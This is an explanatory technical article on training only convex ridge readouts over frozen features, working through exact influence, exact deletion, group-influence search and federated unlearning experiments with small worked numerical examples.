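# Can confining learning to convex readout layers make AI systems more auditable and controllable?

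## What it means to train only a convex readout

A neural network is a chain of arithmetic steps whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. End-to-end training, the usual method, adjusts the weights of every layer together by gradient descent, which takes many small steps that each lower the error on a batch of examples. A simpler design trains only the last layer, the readout, and keeps the rest of the model, the backbone, fixed. The backbone turns an input x into a list of numbers called features, written φ(x). The readout multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. For d features and c outputs, the readout is a d × c table of weights W, and the model's output is φ(x)ᵀW.

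Quan, Wu and Montana (2026), in *Exact Federated Continual Unlearning for Ridge Heads on Frozen Foundation Models*, describe organisations that take a large pretrained model, freeze it and fit a small readout to their own private records. They call this pattern dominant in healthcare, finance and legal services. Its main practical appeal is that training takes little compute. Freezing the backbone also leaves a convex training problem, which can have a single best solution, so some questions about the training data have exact answers.

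### Convexity and the single minimum

Take the smallest possible readout, with one feature and one weight w. Suppose there are two training examples, both with feature value 1, and the target is 0 for one and 1 for the other. Training looks for the w that minimises the squared errors plus a penalty of w², which discourages large weights:

J(w) = w² + (1 − w)² + w² = 3w² − 2w + 1

This is a parabola with its lowest point at w = 1/3. A ball released anywhere on its sides comes to rest there.

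A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. In a convex training problem, every local minimum is therefore a global minimum. If there were a lower point elsewhere, the line to it from the local minimum would slope downhill from the start, and the graph, which lies on or below that line, would have to fall too, so the starting point could not be a minimum. Many different weights can still achieve the same lowest loss, for instance when features outnumber examples. Ridge regularisation, which adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights with λ above zero, makes the training objective curve upwards in every direction and leaves exactly one minimum.

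That minimum is a property of the objective, which is a sum over the training examples, so the order of the examples doesn't affect it. The starting point and the optimiser affect how long the descent takes but not where it ends, provided the optimiser runs to convergence. Quan and colleagues prove a version of this for readouts fitted with ridge regression: the weights depend only on the final set of retained examples, not on the order in which they arrived, which institution held them, or how many additions and deletions came in between. The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, whereas on a computer the order of addition changes the last digits. It also requires a backbone that always returns the same features for the same input.

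The readout also has to come from one joint fit. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) analyses linear models fitted in stages, where each stage uses new data and a penalty for moving away from the previous stage's weights. The final weights depend on the order of the stages, even though each stage is a convex problem with a unique solution. In the two-example problem above, starting at w = 0 with a penalty strength of 1, fitting the target 0 and then the target 1 gives w = 1/2. The reverse order gives 1/4, and the joint fit gives 1/3. The paper also proves that if someone then tries to remove data from both staged models by gradient ascent, which steps uphill on the error for the unwanted examples, the two models' predictions move apart exponentially in the number of steps.

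### Why the path matters in end-to-end training

When layers multiply one another, the training problem is no longer convex. Replacing w with w² crudely models two stacked layers that share a weight. With a target of 1, the error is (1 − w²)², which has two minima, at −1 and +1, with a hump between them. The starting point determines which minimum gradient descent reaches. Here the difference is harmless because both solutions compute the same output.

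In real networks, a tiny change early in training can apparently alter what the network learns. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a small image network at different points in training, slightly changed the weights of one copy, and then trained both on the same data in the same order, with all other randomness held equal. They measured the barrier between the two results, which is how far the error rises along the straight line from one set of final weights to the other. At the start of training, changing a single weight was enough to create a barrier. Reordering the neurons to match the copies up did not reduce the barriers, and the copies' internal representations also differed, which suggests that they had learned different functions. The same change made half a percent of the way through training had much less effect. Pretrained networks were orders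 of magnitude more stable than randomly initialized ones, although for some language models longer pretraining made later fine-tuning less stable.

*Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes how the optimiser's next update depends on the recent sequence of updates and data as well as on the current weights.

An auditor would like to know what effect a given training example had. The natural definition of that effect is how much the model, or one of its outputs, changes when training leaves the example out. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) points out that this definition assumes each data set produces one model, whereas end-to-end training draws a model at random from a distribution of possible ones. The paper proposes measuring how the whole distribution shifts. In a small regression task, removing the example that most affected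 the distribution moved the average prediction only modestly but made the retrained models disagree sharply with one another. Removing a different example moved the average most, so which example mattered more depends on the measure used.

In practice, researchers estimate influence in large networks with influence functions, which use the gradients and the curvature of the error at the trained weights to approximate the effect of leaving an example out. The derivation requires that the weights sit at a true minimum and that the error curves upward in every direction there. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, note that neural networks usually violate both requirements, and that randomness in retraining makes the leave-one-out effect itself unstable. To test how much this matters, they trained small language models with and without the sentences that carry a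 given grammatical pattern or fact. The examples that the estimates ranked highest were relevant on average, but did not always contain the pattern or fact.

Coarser questions have more stable answers. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that the broad pattern of which text domains contribute at which stage is stable across random seeds and data orders, except in one run whose training failed.

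Developers can also fix the path that end-to-end training takes. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) presents an end-to-end training run that different machines can reproduce bit for bit, so many auditors can each replay a few steps and together cover the whole run. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) uses the same approach for deletion, replaying a recorded run without the unwanted text, but its experiments leave open whether this stays exact when training uses several graphics processors. End-to-end training can therefore be exact for someone who keeps the full record and has the computing power to replay it. With a convex readout, this record is unnecessary because the result doesn't depend on the path.

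### Where the fixed features come from

The simplest backbone is a layer of random weights that are never trained. *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (Rahimi and Recht, 2007) uses such a layer to speed up kernel methods, which compare every input with every training example through a similarity function called a kernel and become very slow on large data sets. In one version, each feature projects the input x onto a random direction ω, adds a random shift b and takes the cosine, √2 cos(ω·x + b). Averaged over D such features, the product of two inputs' features approximates the kernel, and for a fixed pair of inputs the chance of an error above ε falls exponentially in Dε². Ridge regression, a fast linear method, then fits the readout. On a forest-cover data set of 522,000 examples, another version built on randomly placed grids reached 2.2% error in 25 minutes, while an exact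 kernel method took 44 hours to reach the same error.

For sequences the counterpart is a reservoir: a fixed, usually random, recurrent network whose changing state supplies the features. Kleyko, Kymn and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Comprehensive Theory of Reservoir Computing*, give the standard form. Leaving out optional terms, the state s at step n is

s(n) = tanh(A s(n − 1) + B u(n))

where u(n) is the current input and A and B are fixed matrices. The idea goes back to Jaeger (2001), in *The “echo state” approach to analysing and training recurrent neural networks*, who credited another group with reaching it independently through models of spiking neurons. Jaeger's central requirement was that the state be an "echo" of the input history, so that whatever state the network started in eventually washes out. Without that property φ would not be a well-defined function of the input at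 all. He proved it under a strict condition on A, and reported that a milder one (no eigenvalue of size 1 or more) had sufficed in every experiment so far.

Jaeger's first example required little training. He fed a sine wave into 100 randomly connected units for 300 steps, discarded the first 100 steps, and used linear regression to fit output weights that would produce half the seventh power of the input. The mean squared error on test data was about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵. In *Adaptive Nonlinear System Identification with Echo State Networks* (2002), he called finding the output weights a "linear, uniquely solvable task".

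Most current systems use a backbone that was trained end to end on other data and then frozen. Its features are far more useful than random ones for images or text, but none of the readout's guarantees apply to the training that produced them. Quan and colleagues state that their method does not reach information stored inside the backbone.

The linearised network stretches the idea of a readout furthest. Let f be a pretrained network with weights w₀. Its first-order expansion around those weights is

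f_lin(x) = f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀)·(w − w₀)

The gradient ∇f(x; w₀) measures how sensitive the output is to each weight and serves as a fixed list of features, one per weight. The model is still highly non-linear in x, but it is linear in w, so training it with a convex loss is a convex problem in all its parameters, often tens of millions. *LQF* (Achille, Golatkar and colleagues, 2020) developed a way to train such models for image classification, and *Tangent Transformers for Composition, Privacy and Removal* (2023) extends the approach to transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

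Exact results about a linearised model hold only approximately for the model in use, unless the two are the same. *Mixed-Privacy Forgetting in Deep Networks* (2020) trains the linearised network directly, so results about the convex problem apply to the model itself. Other work uses linearisation to approximate ordinary fine-tuning. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) prove that penalising distance from the pretrained weights keeps the fine-tuned model near its linearised version. However, their bound loosens as training goes on, and too strong a penalty can reduce performance.

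### Closed-form and iterative readouts

With squared error and a ridge penalty, setting the gradient to zero gives the readout weights W = (S + λI)⁻¹G. The training data enter this formula only through two sums over examples, the sufficient statistics S = Σφφᵀ and G = Σφyᵀ, where φ is an example's feature vector and y is its target. An example can be removed by subtracting its terms from both sums and recomputing W.

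Classifiers more often use logistic loss, which scores predicted probabilities. It is also convex, and with a ridge penalty it has a unique minimum, but no formula gives that minimum because the curvature depends on the weights. Squared error has the same curvature everywhere, whereas under logistic loss each example contributes p(1 − p)φφᵀ, where p is the predicted probability. Removing one example changes the weights, which changes what all the others contribute. *DIVA* (2021) notes more generally that a linear model's best weights can still be a complicated function of the training data, depending on the loss. An iterative solver can get as close to the minimum as needed, and the answer doesn't depend on the path it takes. But computing an example's exact influence then requires solving again without it. An approximate update with a certificate takes less computation. The certificate is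 a computed bound on how far the updated model lies from a reference, such as the retrained model.

A formula for the optimum does not guarantee that it can be computed exactly. The linearised networks of Achille and colleagues have a closed-form optimum, but the matrix in it is far too large to build. They ran gradient descent instead and estimated the influence of individual images from an approximation of the curvature. For a ridge readout with a few thousand features, the matrix is small enough to build and the optimum can be computed directly.

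### Four claims

Nobody appears to have introduced this design as a safety measure. Jaeger wanted recurrent networks that were easy to train, and Rahimi and Recht wanted speed. Achille and colleagues come closest, arguing that models linear in their parameters, with a convex loss, respond predictably to changes in the data. They mention privacy, fairness constraints and tracing the effect of single examples as uses, but their aim was more dependable fine-tuning of image classifiers. The safety case draws on work on unlearning, reservoirs and frozen backbones, and consists of four claims, each of which an experiment could refute.

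1. Influence can be computed exactly. To test this, calculate what the readout would have been without a given example, then retrain without it and compare the weights. They should agree up to rounding.
2. Training can be reversed. After a deletion, the updated readout should equal the one that retraining on the retain set, the data still left, would give. This is exact unlearning, and it should survive a long run of deletions in any order.
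3. The result can be verified. An outsider with the features and targets should be able to confirm that a released readout is the minimum, which for a convex objective only takes a check that the gradient there is zero. The test is whether a tampered readout fails that check.
4. Behaviour can be corrected predictably. Someone who removes examples, changes a label or adjusts a weight should be able to forecast the change in the outputs before making it, and the correction should fix the fault without causing new ones.

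For a ridge readout, the influence of a training example and the result of deleting it can be computed exactly with algebra, so experiments there mostly test the software, rounding error and the computation required. Verification also depends on what an outsider can see, because a readout can be the true minimum for a data set other than the one its maker declared. Correction is hardest because a person has to decide which edit to make, even though the effect of an edit is easy to predict in a linear model. To decide, they have to connect a fault in the outputs to particular examples or features, and several thousand numbers from a frozen network may help them very little.

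## Proofs of exact influence and exact deletion in a ridge readout

Three training examples are enough to check the algebra of a ridge readout by hand. Written as (feature, target), they are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 6). The readout has a single weight w and no constant term, and the penalty strength λ is 1. The first two examples lie on the line y = x and the third lies well above it, so an auditor might want to know how much the third example raised the weight.

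### The formula and its two sums

For an example with features φ and target y, the readout's error is y − Wᵀφ. Multiplying out the squares in the ridge objective gives

J(W) = Σ‖y‖² − 2 tr(WᵀG) + tr(WᵀSW) + λ tr(WᵀW)

where S and G are the sufficient statistics Σφφᵀ and Σφyᵀ, and tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The first term doesn't contain W, so it has no effect on where the minimum lies. The other terms depend on the data only through S and G. In the example, S = 1 + 4 + 9 = 14 and G = 1 + 4 + 18 = 23, so J(w) = 41 − 46w + 15w².

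At the minimum the gradient is zero, which means (S + λI)W = G. For any non-zero vector v, the number vᵀ(S + λI)v equals Σ(φᵀv)² + λ‖v‖², which is positive whenever λ is. The matrix S + λI therefore has an inverse, and the equation has exactly one solution:

W = (S + λI)⁻¹G

For the three examples this is 23/15, or about 1.533.

With d features and c outputs, S has d² entries and G has dc, regardless of the number of examples. Many different data sets have the same S and G. For instance, a single example with feature √14 and target 23/√14 would produce the same weight as the three examples above.

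Totals of the features and targets are not enough to determine the readout's weights. Quan and colleagues show this with two batches in which every target is 1. One batch has the feature vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the other has (1, 1) and (0, 0). The features add up to (1, 1) in both, but S differs because it records which features occur together. With λ = 1, the first batch gives the weights (1/2, 1/2) and the second gives (1/3, 1/3).

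### Deleting one example

Deleting the third example subtracts 9 from S and 18 from G, leaving both equal to 5. The weight becomes 5/6, or about 0.833, a change of −0.700.

With thousands of features, solving the equation again for every training example in turn would be slow. A shortcut gets the same answers from the original fit. Write A for S + λI. Deleting an example turns A into A − φφᵀ, and the Sherman–Morrison formula gives the new inverse in terms of the old one:

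(A − φφᵀ)⁻¹ = A⁻¹ + A⁻¹φφᵀA⁻¹ / (1 − h), where h = φᵀA⁻¹φ

To verify it, multiply the right-hand side by A − φφᵀ. The result is the identity matrix plus φφᵀA⁻¹ times the number −1 + 1/(1 − h) − h/(1 − h), which is zero. Multiplying the new inverse by G − φyᵀ and collecting terms gives the weights without the example:

W₋ = W − A⁻¹φeᵀ / (1 − h)

Here e = y − Wᵀφ is the example's residual, its error under the original fit. *High heritability does not imply accurate prediction* (2020) derives the same update to compute prediction errors in genetics. The error of W₋ on the deleted example is e/(1 − h). This is the leave-one-out residual, the error the readout would make on the example if it had never trained on it.

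For the third example, h = 9/15 = 0.6. The original fit predicts 4.6, so the residual is 1.4, and the leave-one-out residual is 1.4/0.4 = 3.5. Retraining without the example gives the same leave-one-out residual, since the new weight of 5/6 predicts 2.5 and the target is 6. The weight changes by −(3/15) × 3.5 = −0.700, as before. The effect on any other output is the weight change times that input's features. At feature 4, the prediction falls by 2.8, from 6.13 to 3.33.

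Statisticians call h the leverage of the example. It is the share of a change in the example's target that appears in the model's prediction for that example. An argument in *Ridge Regularization* (2020) helps explain this. Suppose the third target had been 2.5, the value predicted by the model fitted to the other two examples. Adding the third example would have left the weight at 5/6, because the example would already have been on the fitted line. Raising its target by 3.5, to the actual value of 6, raises the full fit's prediction from 2.5 to 4.6, which is 0.6 of the increase in the target. When λ is above zero, the leverage of a training example is always below 1.

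An example with high leverage can therefore have a small residual because it pulls the fit towards itself, and an auditor who looks only for large errors may miss it. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Most Influential Subset Selection* that influence functions, the standard estimate in large networks, omit the factor 1/(1 − h) even in linear regression. For the third example, influence functions give −0.28 instead of −0.70. The error is largest for the examples with the highest leverage, so influence functions can also rank examples in the wrong order.

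The exact version takes little extra work. *Long-Memory Reservoir Computing for Data-Scarce Dengue Forecasting* (2026) applies it to a readout with several outputs, where one factorisation of S + λI yields the leverage of every training example. These leverages are the same for all outputs. *A New Formula for Faster Computation of the K-Fold Cross-Validation* (2022) advises against forming the inverse explicitly, because a factorisation gives the leverages without it.

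### What counts as retraining

The formula reproduces retraining only if nothing else in the training changes. Developers often choose λ by cross-validation, which tests candidate values on held-out examples. *Influence of single observations on the choice of the penalty parameter* (2019) studies how a single observation can shift that choice. If retraining would include choosing λ again, subtracting the example from S and G misses its effect on λ.

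Rescaling the features has the same effect. *High heritability does not imply accurate prediction* standardises its data once rather than separately for each training set, and notes that its leave-one-out results therefore differ from those of a full cross-validation. In the running example, the mean feature is 2 with the third example and 1.5 without it, so a readout trained on centred features would still depend on the third example after its deletion, through the mean used for centring.

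Quan and colleagues include a constant term by adding a feature that always equals 1, which leaves the formulas unchanged but penalises the constant. If the constant is not penalised and the features are centred, the denominator becomes 1 − h − 1/n, where n is the number of examples.

The subtraction must also use exactly the features and target that were originally added. Quan and colleagues either recompute the features with the same deterministic backbone or store them when the example arrives. They prove that a deletion is feasible as long as the matrix S + λI stays positive definite afterwards, which it does for any genuine training example. Checking this condition catches some invalid requests. In the running example, deleting a data point with feature 4 would turn 15 into −1. But mistakenly deleting (3, 5) instead of (3, 6) would give a weight of 1.333, and the error would not be detectable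 from the algebra.

### Groups of examples

Deleting a group works the same way. Stack the group's features as the rows of a matrix U and its residuals as the rows of a matrix E. The weights without the group are

W₋ = W − A⁻¹Uᵀ(I − UA⁻¹Uᵀ)⁻¹E

The diagonal entries of UA⁻¹Uᵀ are the leverages of the group's members. The off-diagonal entries, the cross-leverages, measure how much a change in one member's target moves the prediction for another. For a group of k examples, the only new matrix to invert is k × k. Hu and colleagues prove this formula for ordinary least squares and note that their results extend to ridge regression.

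With only three examples, it is easy to list every deletion that leaves some data.

| Deleted examples | S | G | Weight | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 23 | 1.533 | |
| First | 13 | 22 | 1.571 | +0.038 |
| Second | 10 | 19 | 1.727 | +0.194 |
| Third | 5 | 5 | 0.833 | −0.700 |
| First and second | 9 | 18 | 1.800 | +0.267 |
| First and third | 4 | 4 | 0.800 | −0.733 |
| Second and third | 1 | 1 | 0.500 | −1.033 |

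Every row is exact, but the effects are not additive. Deleting the second example alone raises the weight by 0.194, and deleting the third alone lowers it by 0.700. Deleting both lowers it by 1.033, about twice the 0.506 decrease obtained by summing the separate effects.

This happens because the third example determines whether the second raises or lowers the weight. With the third present, the fitted line runs above the second example (residual −1.067), so the second example lowers the weight. After the third is deleted, the penalty keeps the line below the second example (residual +0.333), so the second example raises the weight, and deleting it lowers the weight by another 0.333. A single number therefore can't describe the second example's influence, because that influence depends on which other examples remain.

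Hu and colleagues describe two forms of this interaction. In cancellation, deleting two examples has less effect than deleting one of them, even though each deletion alone moves the output in the same direction. In amplification, the joint effect exceeds the sum of the individual effects. The clearest case is a duplicated record. If a data set holds c copies, each with leverage h, deleting all of them has c(1 − h)/(1 − ch) times the effect of deleting one, which is six times for two copies with leverage 0.4. Deleting only one copy has fairly little effect because the other still constrains the fit, so an audit that tests one record at a time will underestimate the influence of anything a contributor submitted twice.

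### Searching for the most influential group

An auditor who already has a group in mind, such as all the records from one hospital, can compute exactly how that group influences an output. Finding out whether any small group controls the output is much harder. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2020) poses this problem for economics, where the quantity of interest is usually one coefficient. The paper defines the Most Influential Set as the examples, up to a given fraction of the data, whose removal changes that quantity most. In data from a microcredit trial in Mexico, it finds one observation out of about 16,500 whose removal reverses the sign of the estimated effect on household profit.

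Checking every group of examples is difficult because there are so many groups. A data set of 400 examples has over a billion groups of four. Even with a fast deletion formula, checking them all soon takes too long as the groups get larger. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026) calculate in *Finding Most Influential Sets* that, at a microsecond per group, checking every group of 10 among 100 examples would take roughly 200 days, and checking every group of 11 would take about four and a half years.

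Ranking the examples by their individual effects is much faster, but it gives the wrong answer in the table above. Suppose the auditor wants the two deletions that lower the weight most. The third example ranks first because deleting it alone changes the weight by −0.700. Deleting the first example raises the weight less than deleting the second, so the ranking picks the first and third, which together change the weight by −0.733. Deleting the second and third lowers it most. Broderick and colleagues use a ranking of this kind, based on influence functions, and then refit once without the chosen examples. If the refit overturns the conclusion, this proves the conclusion was fragile. If it doesn't, some other small group might still overturn it.

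A better heuristic deletes the most influential example, refits, and repeats. This greedy method solves the three-example problem because, after the third example is deleted, the second has more influence than the first. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) compared it with several alternatives on ordinary least squares, and it was the only method that passed every test. Some of the others failed with just one feature and a constant term. However, the greedy method cannot undo an early choice. Konrad and Kuschnig give a five-point example in which the most influential single point isn't in the most influential group of three, and in data from a microcredit trial in Mongolia the greedy search made a wrong choice and never recovered.

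For a model with a single weight, Konrad and Kuschnig's own method always finds the best group. The drop in the weight from deleting a group R is a ratio of two sums over the group:

w − w₋ = Σφe / (S + λ − Σφ²)

The method starts with a guess η for the largest possible ratio, gives each example the score φe + ηφ², and selects the k examples with the highest scores. That group's ratio becomes the next guess. In the running example, η = 0 gives the scores −0.53, −2.13 and 4.20, so the method selects the first and third examples, with a ratio of 0.733. At η = 0.733 the scores are 0.20, 0.80 and 10.80, so it selects the second and third, with a ratio of 1.033. Another round selects the same pair, so the search stops. This group is optimal because it maximises the numerator minus η times the denominator, and when that maximum is zero, no group can have a ratio above η. On a million examples with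 groups of 100,000, the search took less than 200 milliseconds.

Konrad and Kuschnig also applied it to frozen features. They reduced the embeddings of each of 5,749 sentence pairs to one number, the similarity between the two embeddings, and fitted human similarity ratings to it. One pair had a fitted score of 0.81, and pushing that score above 1, the top of the scale, required removing 2,545 training pairs. That is reassuring about this prediction, but a typical readout has hundreds or thousands of features. With several features, the denominator becomes a matrix and the problem no longer reduces to a simple ranking.

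Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions*, study how much data must be removed to bring a chosen coefficient of a least-squares fit to zero, allowing fractions of an example to be removed. They show that the problem quickly gets harder as the number of features grows. Their exact algorithm takes time n^O(d³) for n examples and d features, and they prove that no exact algorithm can run in time n^o(d) if the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are, is true. For the 768 features that Quan and colleagues use, this rules out any practical method that is guaranteed to give the exact answer on every data set. Price and Silwal (2022), in *Hardness and Algorithms for Robust and Sparse Optimization*, prove that it is hard even to approximate the solution to a related problem, choosing which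 k examples to ignore so that the rest fit as well as possible.

For an audit, though, it may be enough to show that no group smaller than some size would change the output, without finding the exact answer. *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (Freund and Hopkins, 2023) reported major computational bottlenecks in doing this with only three features. *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2024) then produced bounds that hold for any data set and take time roughly proportional to n²d to compute. One test used a published regression, with 3,895 observations and 209 features, on whether democracies report economic growth more accurately than dictatorships. Earlier searches had found a group of 110 observations, or 2.8%, whose removal reverses the conclusion. The new method proved in 25 seconds that no group of up to 0.7% could do so, which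 puts the smallest such group between 0.7% and 2.8% of the data. In another regression, the two bounds met at five observations out of 4,543.

These bounds could carry over to readouts. Rubinstein and Hopkins note that the direction of interest can be the features of a new input, in which case the bound gives the number of training examples someone would have to remove to push the prediction for that input across a decision threshold. Their software handles up to about 30,000 examples and 1,000 features on one processor core. It assumes least squares without a penalty, but a ridge penalty has the same effect as adding d artificial examples with target zero. In the running example, the penalty acts like one more data point at (1, 0). A bound that covers removing any of the examples, real or artificial, also covers removing only real ones, although it may be looser than necessary.

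### Order and location of the data

Because influence is not additive, it is ambiguous how much credit to assign each example, but the final readout is the same regardless of the order of deletion. Deleting the second example and then the third changes the weight by +0.194 and then by −1.227. Deleting the third and then the second changes it by −0.700 and then by −0.333. The final weight is 0.500 in both cases.

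Quan and colleagues prove the general case in a few lines. The sums S and G don't depend on the order or grouping of their terms, and deleting an example cancels its earlier addition. Any sequence of additions and deletions that ends with the same retain set therefore gives the same S and G, and so the same W as retraining on that set.

The same argument applies to data spread over several institutions. Suppose one hospital holds the first and third examples and another holds the second. The first sends the sums 10 and 19, the second sends 4 and 4, and a server adds them to get 14 and 23. Neither hospital has to share its records, although Quan and colleagues warn that the sums can still leak information about the features and labels. If the hospitals instead trained separate readouts and averaged their weights, 1.727 and 0.800, they would get 1.264 rather than the correct 1.533.

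The server can then either solve for W from scratch, which takes on the order of d³ steps, or update the old inverse for a batch of r examples, which takes about rd² + r³ steps. Both methods give the same W in exact arithmetic, but the second accumulates rounding error over long sequences of deletions.

In the theorem, each copy of a record is a separate example. If a person's record appears twice in the data and only one copy is deleted, the resulting readout exactly matches one retrained on data that still contain the other copy.

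### Deletion as a statement about probabilities

Most definitions of unlearning compare probabilities, because end-to-end training is random. *SoK* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses a common definition with two tolerances, ε and ζ. For every set of possible models, the probability that unlearning produces a model in the set must be at most e^ε times the probability that retraining does, plus ζ, and the same must hold with unlearning and retraining swapped. Unlearning is exact when both tolerances are zero. Fitting a ridge readout involves no randomness, so exact unlearning there means that the weights after unlearning equal the weights after retraining.

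Quan and colleagues extend the result to a model that also represents its own uncertainty. In this model, each target equals Wᵀφ plus Gaussian noise with variance σ², and each weight has a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance τ² before any data are seen. If λ = σ²/τ², the posterior (the distribution of the weights given the data) is Gaussian, with the ridge solution as its mean and covariance σ²(S + λI)⁻¹ for each output. The posterior also depends on the data only through S and G, so after a deletion it is identical to the posterior from retraining. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, is therefore zero.

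This is a stronger property than having the right weights. With σ² and τ² both equal to 1, the posterior variance in the running example is 1/15, and deleting the third example raises it to 1/6. If a developer corrected the weight to 0.833 but kept the old variance, the predictions would be right, but the divergence from the retrained posterior would be about 0.16. The old variance would also reveal the magnitude of the deleted example's feature, because the reciprocals of the two variances differ by 15 − 6 = 9, which is the square of that feature.

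The result assumes that the noise variance σ² is fixed in advance. A developer who estimates it from the data also needs the sum of the squared targets, which is the first term in J(W), and must subtract the deleted example's contribution from that sum too.

### Logistic loss

Under logistic loss with a ridge penalty, the minimum is still unique, so order and location still don't matter. But in general no fixed-size summary can replace the training examples, so a developer who honours deletion requests by solving again has to store the features of every retained example.

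*On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) analyses the two usual ways to estimate influence without solving for the weights again. Both start at the trained weights and divide the gradient of the deleted examples by a curvature. Influence functions use the curvature of the full data set, while a Newton step uses the curvature of the remaining data. The Newton step is exact for squared error because the curvature is constant. In the running example, the gradient term is 3 × 1.4 = 4.2. Dividing it by the full curvature of 15 gives 0.28, the same underestimate as before, and dividing it by the remaining curvature of 6 gives the correct 0.70.

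A logistic-loss version of this example keeps the three features, labels the first two examples as class 0 and the third as class 1, and uses a penalty of ½w². The best weight is exactly 0, so the model assigns a probability of one half to every example. Deleting the third example and solving again gives a weight of −0.715. Influence functions estimate −0.333, and a Newton step gives −0.667. The Newton step falls short because the curvature changes between 0 and the new minimum. A second Newton step reaches −0.714.

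How much this matters depends on the numbers of examples n, features d and deletions k. Rubinstein and Hopkins work out the rates for logistic regression on Gaussian features, a deliberately simple model, when d and k are both much smaller than √n. For a random group of k examples, the Newton step differs from the retrained weights by about kd/n², ignoring logarithmic factors. When d is much larger than k, the error of influence functions is larger by a factor of about √(d/k). For one deletion from a readout with 768 features, that factor would be nearly 30, although the theory applies only with well over half a million examples. Influence functions remain popular because they can reuse one inverse Hessian for every query, whereas the Newton step needs a new one for each group.

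A developer who needs exact answers can instead train the classifier with squared error on the class labels. *Prevalidated ridge regression is a highly-efficient drop-in replacement for logistic regression* (2024) proposes such a classifier for data with many features, and builds it using the leave-one-out predictions from the leverage formula.

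## Experiments on tracing and deleting training data

The deletion proofs assume exact arithmetic, but real software rounds numbers and moves data between machines. Quan and colleagues tested how well the guarantees hold under these conditions. They simulated a federated system, in which many data holders, called clients, train a shared model without pooling their records. Each of 100 clients ran its records through the same frozen backbone and sent the server only sums. Three image tasks used DINOv2, a pretrained vision model, as the backbone. A tweet sentiment task used a version of RoBERTa, a language model, pretrained on Twitter posts. Both models produce 768 features.

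After each request, the server either solved for the readout again or updated the old inverse. On every task, both methods had test accuracy within 0.04 percentage points of a ridge readout fitted to all the data in one place.

| Task | Ridge, data in one place | Ridge, from clients' sums | Federated gradient training | FATS | Exact-Fun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 98.0% | 98.0% | 97.4% | 96.3% | 96.6% |
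| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 86.4% | 86.4% | 85.7% | 86.2% | 84.7% |
| FeMNIST (handwritten characters) | 80.8% | 80.8% | 76.2% | 72.2% | 75.6% |
| Sentiment140 (tweets) | 82.9% | 82.9% | 82.6% | 82.6% | 81.9% |

The three methods on the right also train a linear readout on the same frozen features, but use gradient descent over 60 to 120 rounds of communication. FATS and Exact-Fun are earlier exact deletion methods that try to avoid retraining. FATS trains on small samples of clients and records, so the records to be deleted were often never used in training. Exact-Fun rounds the weights to a coarse grid and retrains only if a deletion would change the rounded values. All three methods minimise cross-entropy, the multi-class version of logistic loss, so Quan and colleagues warn against attributing the accuracy gaps to exactness.

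### Rounding, speed and privacy

A direct test of exactness on FeMNIST compared the federated readout's weights with those of the central fit, dividing the size of the difference by the size of the weights. When the server used double-precision numbers, which carry about 16 digits, the result was at most about 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ with the data spread over 10, 50 or 100 clients. With single precision, the usual format for neural networks, it rose to about 10⁻⁴ for the server that updated the inverse and 5 × 10⁻³ for the one that solved again each time. An auditor could easily mistake the larger difference, half a percent, for tampering or an incomplete deletion. The paper attributes most of the error to adding up large entries in S. The backbone can stay in single precision because both fits use the same features.

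They then deleted data from the CIFAR-10 readout in steps of 20% of the original training set. Each step took about 45 seconds. The clients spent about 6 seconds computing their sums, and coordinating them took most of the rest. Deletions this large forced FATS and Exact-Fun to retrain almost completely. In a second test, 200 requests each deleted a single example. FATS and Exact-Fun handled many of these without retraining, but an occasional request triggered lengthy retraining, and their total time was orders of magnitude longer than the ridge readout's. Adding the deleted examples back returned the readout to the original central solution with only small deviations.

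These savings are relative to many rounds of federated gradient descent. An organisation with all its features in one place can more simply refit the ridge readout. Solving for the weights with 768 features takes roughly 768³, or 450 million, operations, which is well under a second on current hardware. Subtraction is most useful when the records are scattered or too numerous to process again.

Sending sums also protects a deleted record less than it protects the original batch. When a deletion request concerns one example, the client's update to G is φyᵀ. For a classification label, y has a single 1 among zeros, so the server can read the deleted example's feature vector from one column of the update and its label from that column's position. Quan and colleagues suggest secure aggregation, which shows the server only the total over all clients, but this hides nothing if only one client has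 a change to report. They also suggest adding noise to the sums, which would make the readout inexact.

### Exact deletion by retraining less

Exact deletion is also possible without a convex readout. In 2019 Bourtoule and colleagues proposed SISA, which splits the training data into shards, trains one model on each and combines their predictions by voting. To delete an example, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. This works for any kind of model, including networks trained end to end.

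With sharding, each model sees only part of the data, which can lower accuracy. Tavory, Gade and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics*, measured the trade-off between accuracy and retraining time on Covertype, a data set for predicting forest type from map data. With 5 shards, accuracy was 72.0% and retraining a shard took 3.4 seconds. With 200 shards, accuracy was 70.6% and retraining a shard took 0.03 seconds. Sharding saves less time when deletions come in batches. With 5 shards, a batch of 20 random deletions affects 4.9 shards on average, so almost all of them need retraining.

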